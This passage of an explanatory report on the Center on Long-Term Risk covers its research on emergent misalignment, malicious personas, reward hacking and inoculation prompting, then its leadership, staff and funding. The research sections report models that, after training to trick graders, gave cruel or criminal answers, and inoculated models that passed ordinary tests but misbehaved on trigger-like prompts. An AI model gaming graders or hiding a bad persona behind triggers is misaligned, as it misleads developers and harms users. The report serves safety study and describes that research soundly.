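Nadaf's study of a smaller Qwen model offers some evidence for the persona explanation. He found a pattern of internal activity, present before any harmful training, that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When he blocked this pattern during the harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. And when he trained the same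 model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers no more often than after the security-class version, so his results don't reproduce the most revealing comparison.

Other work suggests that the persona explanation is incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to keep different characters apart. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved badly described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. This is a problem for CLR because its approach is useful only to the extent that a model's traits occur together predictably.

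### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

CLR also contributed to a study of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a test or scoring system instead of doing the task properly. Mia Taylor was the first author, with Betley and Evans among her co-authors. They trained models on more than a thousand harmless examples, such as poems and short programs written to trick a grader. After this training, GPT-4.1 also generated fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and responses encouraging users to poison their husbands.

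A CLR case study found that training examples can make a model misaligned even when they don't involve bad behavior. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after it was trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible remedy on several of these problems. CLR led the work, and six of the paper's seven authors gave it as an affiliation. The method adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. For example, Tan and colleagues wanted a model to learn to write in capital letters from answers that were both capitalized and in Spanish. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples. When they removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English,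 though still often in capitals.

To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, this reduced GPT-4.1-mini's misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. The model already has a reason to write insecure code, so it doesn't need to become more malicious in general to fit the examples.

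The remedy has an important weakness. Tan and colleagues noticed that some instructions, even "You write secure code", could still bring out the misbehavior. A more thorough study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including Tan, 2026), found that inoculated models could pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning. Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar drawback. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as code.

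A developer could therefore mistake a model with a hidden bad persona for a safe one. Dubiński and colleagues still think the technique may be worth using, because it often removes misbehavior in ordinary use and can reduce it even when a trigger is present. They report that Anthropic has used it to train its commercial models, which is good evidence that other specialists found CLR's research useful. CLR notes that Anthropic worked on the technique at the same time, so CLR can't claim all the credit.

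Much of CLR's research in 2026 was on improving inoculation. One paper introduced "inoculation adapters", removable model components that already have the unwanted trait. Researchers attach an adapter while the model learns a task and discard it afterward, so training puts less pressure on the model itself to acquire the trait. The adapters worked well in comparisons with four other methods and left fewer surprising triggers than inoculation prompts, but the size of the improvement was uncertain. The versions that best preserved the desired traits tended to be worse at suppressing the unwanted ones.

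### Asking AI companies to leave room for SPIs

In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help, but he worries that early AI systems or their developers could accidentally make this impossible.

Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt one when it cannot consult a human. AI systems could also rule out SPIs by rushing to commit themselves, like the drivers in Chicken.

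CLR started drafting proposals for AI companies in 2025 and held a workshop on them in February 2026. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, participants from outside said it needed to clear up more of the theory and test AI models for unambiguously bad behavior. The agenda CLR published in April reflects this advice and has three parts:

- **Evaluations.** CLR wants to find out when current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, misunderstand what an SPI is, or make a high-stakes decision without considering one. It would share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies.
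- **Theory and a pitch to companies.** CLR is studying when each party would want to join an SPI and what might prevent it. It plans to use the results to persuade technical staff at AI companies to take cheap precautions, and doesn't intend to ask for expensive changes to training.
- **Preparation for automated research.** CLR is building a set of test problems to learn which parts of SPI research it can safely leave to AI. In April, DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material.

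CLR isn't ready to make detailed requests because SPIs could encourage higher demands. For example, an AI might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. The other side loses nothing by joining, since it faces the same demand either way. But the prospect of an SPI has raised that demand, so if the other side refuses, conflict is more likely than it would have been without the SPI.

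DiGiovanni hasn't decided whether a good SPI must avoid this. If it must, companies may need to give an AI its surrogate goal before anyone makes other decisions about how it will bargain. He also warns that results from current models may not apply to future ones. His plan to ask only for precautions that take little effort is appropriate given how much remains unsettled.

By the summer, CLR had published a short report on its first evaluations and some explanations of the theory, but it said progress was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity on this agenda". It scheduled an online course, the SPI Fundamentals Program, for 3 to 28 August. Participants would spend five to seven hours a week on readings, exercises and discussion, and could do a paid project the week after. CLR wanted people with backgrounds in subjects such as game theory, economics or computer science, but didn't require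 them to know its work. It planned to hire SPI researchers and would use the course to look for suitable candidates.

Most of the new research effort was going into personas, although CLR's website presents the two agendas side by side. Six of the eight research fellows that summer worked on personas and one on SPIs. CLR also led three persona projects with 15 participants in SPAR, an outside mentoring program.

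### How far CLR's purpose changed

In its December 2025 annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk still described its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. By August 2026, its mission statement listed "harmful propensities in AI systems" before "cooperation failures between such systems".

CLR now considers cruelty a priority even if it doesn't lead to conflict, but this is a smaller change than the new wording might suggest. CLR had studied spite for years as a possible cause of conflict, and in 2020 it began asking whether AI systems might want to create suffering. It also kept its underlying aim of reducing s-risks, which it still named in another summary on its website that August.

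In mid-2026 CLR decided to concentrate its persona research on malevolent personas. Its earlier publications that year were mostly about how to make models learn some personality traits and not others. The new focus resembles the work on malevolent people that Althaus and Baumann began in 2020. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* describes malevolence as a general factor that explains why traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. CLR's idea of a persona is very similar. If models learn this pattern from human writing, training that encourages one malicious trait could bring out the others.

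There may be more opportunities to prevent harmful AI personas than human malevolence, because developers can change an AI's training and test the result before they release it. Society can try to keep malevolent people out of power, but it can do little to change their personalities.

CLR didn't explain the decision in its summer update. One likely reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had begun studying emergent misalignment, so a small charity could add less by studying it in general. Few of them share CLR's reason to care about sadism. Focusing on sadism also answers a natural criticism of the earlier persona research, which was useful to almost anyone who wants safe AI but had no special connection to astronomical suffering.

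The new focus depends on powerful AI systems resembling current ones, which *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges is a bet. A perfectly rational AI's behavior might follow entirely from its goals, beliefs and way of making decisions, leaving nothing for a persona to explain. Very intensive training might produce certain tendencies whatever character the AI started with, or its character might be too alien for human psychology to describe. CLR's researchers wrote that they nevertheless knew of nothing they could study today with a much better chance of applying to future systems. One reader objected that current models already have a more stable sense of self than the idea of a simulator playing arbitrary characters implies, because so much of their training now consists of acting and seeing the results.

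The existing experiments show that models sometimes give cruel answers or recommend crimes, but not that a model has a lasting desire for others to suffer and would pursue it even when this hindered its other goals. CLR is most concerned with that second possibility. Its research on spite addresses the question more directly, but CLR had not published that work by the end of 2025. Even so, researchers can check claims about current models much more easily than claims about bargaining between future ones, and outsiders have already tested and corrected some of CLR's results.

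In the summer CLR said it would soon publish an updated agenda on malevolent personas, but its research page didn't include one on 3 December 2026. The page did include DiGiovanni's plans for SPI research in 2027, which he thought might change after feedback from experts. CLR published its previous annual review on 4 December 2025, and a 2026 review doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

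## Who led, staffed and funded the organization

Between 2018 and 2025, leadership of the organization passed from two co-directors to a group of managers, then to a single executive director, and then to a managing director who had started as a summer fellow. Most of the research staff also turned over. The board and the funders changed less, and two former leaders have had ties to both.

### Leaders from 2018 to 2024

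The dates in the table come from CLR's reviews and from the lists of senior managers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts.

| Person | Posts | Left or stepped down | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | Co-founder; Co-Executive Director | June 2020 | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher from 2020; later Lead Researcher | 2022 | Forecasting work that benefits from being in an AI company |
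| Stefan Torges | Co-Executive Director of EAF from 2018; later Director of Operations | June 2023 | None |
| Jesse Clifton | Research Director; Lead Researcher until August 2023, then Executive Director | January 2025 | Cluelessness |

Vollmer left three months after the organization took its new name. In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave no reason for his departure and said it was trying out a new director, whom it didn't name. Alfredo Parra, the chief operating officer, and Daniel Kestenholz, a part-time analyst, left the same year. Torges, a former co-director of the organization, and Amrit Sidhu-Brar took over their work, which included running operations.

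By December 2021, four people were managing CLR together. According to its first accounts, Clifton led the research group on conflict, Emery Cooper and Kokotajlo led smaller research projects, and Torges led operations and community building.

Kokotajlo was the first of the four to leave. He joined OpenAI's governance team. In a testimonial for CLR, he said that he had mostly been forecasting AI progress, that he had been very happy at CLR and that he might return one day. In one fundraising appeal, CLR dated his departure to both early 2022 and the middle of that year. The accounts list April as his last month in management.

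Torges resigned in June 2023. Cooper left management that August, the same month Clifton became executive director. In CLR's review of 2023, Clifton reported that a single director had replaced the group of four, but he didn't explain why. By then he was the only one of the four still in management.

The trustees later wrote that Clifton stepped down in late 2024, but he announced it on 31 January 2025, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts list him as a manager until that month. The board most likely knew of his decision before the end of 2024 and needed some weeks to arrange the succession. The new leaders formally started in February.

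The person in charge of operations changed even more often. Five people held the role between 2020 and 2025: Parra, Torges, Sidhu-Brar, Harry Day (for about six months in 2024) and Abraham Rowe (part-time).

CLR paid its managers modestly by the standards of AI research. In 2024 five employees earned £60,000 or more, and none earned over £80,000. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, which probably made it harder for CLR to keep staff, though none of those who left gave money as a reason.

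### Staff and turnover

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about ten full-time equivalents in late 2020. In November 2026 it listed nine staff and four research affiliates. This suggests little or no growth in six years, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one is a headcount that doesn't reflect hours worked. At least one affiliate was also studying for a master's degree.

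The team was larger in between, though its size varied less than the official figures suggest. The Charity Commission lists 15 employees for the first accounting period, 13 for 2023 and 17 for 2024. The first figure is a head count, while the second is adjusted for part-time work. The same adjustment would reduce the first figure to 9, averaged over eighteen months. But the staff probably moved to the English charity only at the end of 2021, so the average for the twelve months of 2022 would be 13.5.

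The 2024 figure also looks doubtful as a measure of growth, because the reported average number of staff rose by a third while total staff costs fell from £937,419 to £856,649. CLR may have counted its summer fellows or people on short contracts. It therefore probably had around 13 full-time posts in 2022 and 2023, and perhaps not many more in 2024.

Few people stayed throughout. Of the six people CLR hired for its research team in 2020, only Maxime Riché was still on the staff in November 2026. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) names ten researchers who worked there that year. Four years later:

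- Riché was still a researcher, Anthony DiGiovanni led the work on SPIs, and Tristan Cook was managing director;
- Clifton and Mia Taylor were trustees, and Kokotajlo was an advisor;
- Cooper, Anni Leskelä, Nicolas Macé and Julian Stastny had no current role on the team page, which still named all of them except Leskelä as past summer fellows.

Seven of the ten had left the staff, but three of them still had a formal role. DiGiovanni was the only member of the January 2025 conceptual team still on the staff. Only Clifton is known to have given the arguments for cluelessness as his reason for stepping down.

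CLR has replaced many of those who left with people from its summer research fellowship. Cook, DiGiovanni and Niels Warncke, who took over the empirical research in 2025, all started as fellows, as did Taylor and two of the four affiliates. CLR lists 65 fellows between 2020 and 2026. Most never joined the staff, and some went to other AI safety or effective altruism organizations, including Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. CLR counts this as a benefit of the program, but it acknowledged in 2022 that it hadn't systematically assessed how much the program had affected fellows' careers.

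In 2020 CLR also worried that the people interested in s-risks were disproportionately white and male, possibly more so than effective altruists in general. Several staff members said they would thrive better in a more diverse team. CLR already hid applicants' identities while scoring their work and made it easier for people from underrepresented groups to get through the first rounds. It concluded that the remaining problem was its weak ties to people from these groups before they applied, and suggested relying less on informal networking.

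### How departures reduced the community work

CLR recruits many people from its own programs, so cuts to community building can affect its research a few years later. In 2022 it held more than 150 calls and meetings with people who might work on s-risks, ran two introductory courses and organized a retreat for 33 participants. It estimated that perhaps five to ten of the people it had spoken to could become very valuable members of the community.

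CLR's community staff left in 2023, and it couldn't replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. Winston Oswald-Drummond became community manager at the end of the year. In early 2024, 23 people took the introductory course, and ten fellows came that summer.

Community work shrank again in late 2024. The trustees attributed this to changes in leadership and strategy and to the end of temporary contracts. In 2025 CLR continued its career calls and completed an online course but put most other community activities aside.

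CLR also took only four summer fellows that year, despite a record number of applications. It said it had kept the group small to choose fellows carefully and supervise them well. This is plausible, though with so many experienced researchers leaving, CLR may not have had enough mentors for a larger group. It planned to hire a community coordinator in 2026, and by November Santeri Tani was its research community manager.

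### The board of trustees

The trustees are ultimately responsible for CLR but leave daily management to the staff. They choose CLR's leaders and hold them to account, decide how to organize it, discuss strategy with the staff and settle internal conflicts. They also review the managers' pay every year but receive none themselves. Two trustees sit on the committee that evaluates grants. In 2022 the trustees dealt with the new office, hiring and promotions, and the budget.

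| Trustee | Appointed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly (chair) | 7 July 2021 | 3 July 2023 |
| Daniel Kestenholz | 7 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 |
| Jonas Vollmer | 7 July 2021 | Between October 2025 and November 2026 |
| Max Daniel | 13 September 2021 | Still serving |
| Tobias Baumann | 1 December 2021 | Still serving |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 18 January 2022 | Still serving |
| Stefan Torges | July 2023 | Still serving |
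| Jesse Clifton | By November 2026 | Still serving |
| Mia Taylor | By November 2026 | Still serving |

The exact dates come from the accounts and the Charity Commission's register. Vollmer was still a trustee when the board approved the 2024 accounts in October 2025. By November 2026 he was one of CLR's advisors, and Clifton and Taylor had joined the board.

At least four of the six current trustees once held senior posts in the organization: Torges, Clifton, Taylor and Daniel, who was executive director of FRI in 2017. They know the work well, and the s-risk field is so small that CLR would have trouble finding qualified trustees with no connection to the organization. The disadvantage is that the trustees, who are supposed to question CLR's leaders, are mostly their predecessors and former colleagues.

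However, the two newest trustees are unlikely to approve of everything automatically, since both stopped leading CLR's work over doubts about its priorities. Both had said they wanted to stay involved with the people working on s-risks.

### Accounts and fundraising appeals

The table shows the charity's finances since it became independent. "Related parties" are donors with close ties to CLR.

| | July 2021 to Dec. 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
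|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3,375,081 | £3,043,328 | £2,310,362 |
| Spending | £1,720,947 | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |
| Surplus or deficit | +£1,654,134 | +£1,035,592 | −£45,397 |
| Income from grants | £3,302,947 | £3,020,753 | £2,093,892 |
| Income from related parties | £2,731,439 | £1,631,234 | £471,584 |
| Cash at the end of the period | £914,356 | £2,070,934 | £2,520,823 |

The latest accounts in the Commission's entry are those for 2024. For 2025, CLR's Transparency page lists a budget but no accounts.

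CLR was already short of reserves before it became independent. In October 2020 it had $950,000, enough for about six and a half months. It asked for $550,000 to raise its reserves to a year's worth.

In its appeal at the end of 2022, CLR announced a more serious shortfall. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff voluntarily took less pay. With these savings, it had enough money for six months. CLR blamed unnamed "recent events", which probably included the collapse that November of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of effective altruism's largest donors.

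The shortfall is hard to see in the accounts, which show a surplus of £1.65 million for the same period. But £569,634 of CLR's £1,535,347 in unrestricted funds consisted of building improvements, furniture and computers it had already paid for, which left £965,713. The trustees estimated three months' expenses at about £430,000, so the remainder would have lasted between six and seven months, close to what CLR told its donors.

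CLR set three fundraising goals. The minimum was $750,000, enough to extend its reserves to nine months and give it time to seek a large institutional grant in the first half of 2023. With $2,170,000 it would have had twelve months of reserves and could have reversed some of the cuts. With $3,180,000 it could also have hired a few more people. When a reader asked whether a gift would be wasted if CLR missed its goals, CLR answered that the money would still help delay or limit any cuts.

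The appeal included an unusually lukewarm endorsement from Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought CLR occasionally made small amounts of progress and spent too much effort on "obvious dead-ends", but he was glad CLR was doing the work because nobody else was even trying.

CLR's income in 2023 was over £3 million, and its cash more than doubled. The accounts don't show how much of the income came in response to the appeal, but more than half came from related parties, so donors close to CLR seem to have done much to rescue it.

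CLR described its 2023 budget as significantly smaller than its 2022 budget, but its recorded spending rose because accountants spread the cost of office improvements over several years. If these improvements are counted when CLR bought them, and the later write-downs are left out, spending fell by about a quarter, from about £2.24 million in the first period to about £1.73 million in 2023.

In December 2023 CLR was $770,000 short of its target budget for the next year. It wanted to hire more researchers, run a larger fellowship and pay for more computing. It was also considering sending some staff to the San Francisco Bay Area, but the 2024 accounts don't mention an office there. CLR's income fell by about a quarter in 2024. Its spending rose, partly because of the cost of leaving the Kentish Town office, and it ended the year with a small deficit.

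In December 2025, CLR set a fundraising target of $400,000 to pay for growth rather than survival. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher on strategic readiness and the community coordinator, and to keep twelve months of reserves. By November 2026, the empirical team had four members and CLR had filled a community post, so it evidently found the money for at least part of the plan.

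### The main funders

The Center on Long-Term Risk names four institutional donors on its current Transparency page: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. The page doesn't list how much each has given. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had granted the Effective Altruism Foundation nearly $2.3 million as of July 2022.

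Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, is the funder with the closest ties to CLR. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and took its current name in early 2025. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, roughly ten times what CLR spent in 2024. It focuses on conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. The first two have also been priorities of CLR. CLR has advised Macroscopic on its grants.

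Two former leaders of CLR have worked for Macroscopic, one of its main donors. Vollmer co-founded Macroscopic and co-led it, probably while he was a CLR trustee. CLR writes that he did so after leading CLR, but if the 2019 founding date is right, he was still co-director of EAF when Macroscopic began. Clifton took a part-time job at Macroscopic when he stepped down in 2025. If he still has that job, he works for a major CLR donor while serving as a CLR trustee.

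CLR discloses these connections in its accounts, and the trustees say they make all decisions under a conflict-of-interest policy. An earlier version of CLR's Transparency page listed the other three institutions as examples of donors but left out Macroscopic.

The same small circle helped create the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity. CLR's staff advised on its founding, and Macroscopic, under its first name, promised the foundation $15 million in 2021. The foundation later gave CLR a grant for its research on spite. A grant from within this circle is weaker evidence of the quality of CLR's work than one from a funder without such ties, though it is natural, and not improper, for people who agree about a neglected problem to fund one another.

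Macroscopic also invested early in Anthropic, which has used CLR's research on inoculation prompting. If Macroscopic still holds those shares, part of the money available for CLR's safety research depends on Anthropic's success.

### How far CLR depends on a few donors

Grants made up about 98% of CLR's income in the first accounting period, 99% in 2023 and 91% in 2024. Direct donations to CLR were £8,904 in 2023 and £172,252 in 2024. Individuals gave somewhat more than these figures show, because EAF also collected gifts for CLR and passed them on, and CLR probably recorded that money as grants.

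The falling share of income from related parties shows that CLR found other sources of money, but not necessarily many more donors, because one large foundation could have replaced another. A donor also stops being a related party if the person who connected it to the charity leaves. Without knowing how much each foundation gave, it is impossible to calculate how much CLR would lose if its largest donor withdrew.

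Because CLR relied on a few foundations, its funding was vulnerable to falls in their wealth. An earlier version of the EA Forum's entry on Polaris put its wealth at around $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 the figure was around $200 million. This fall came months before CLR's shortfall and may have contributed to it.

The trustees list loss of funding among CLR's main risks and hold reserves in case it happens. At the end of 2024, CLR had £2.5 million in unrestricted funds, slightly more than it had spent that year. This would give it about a year to replace a major donor, roughly twice as long as it had in 2022.
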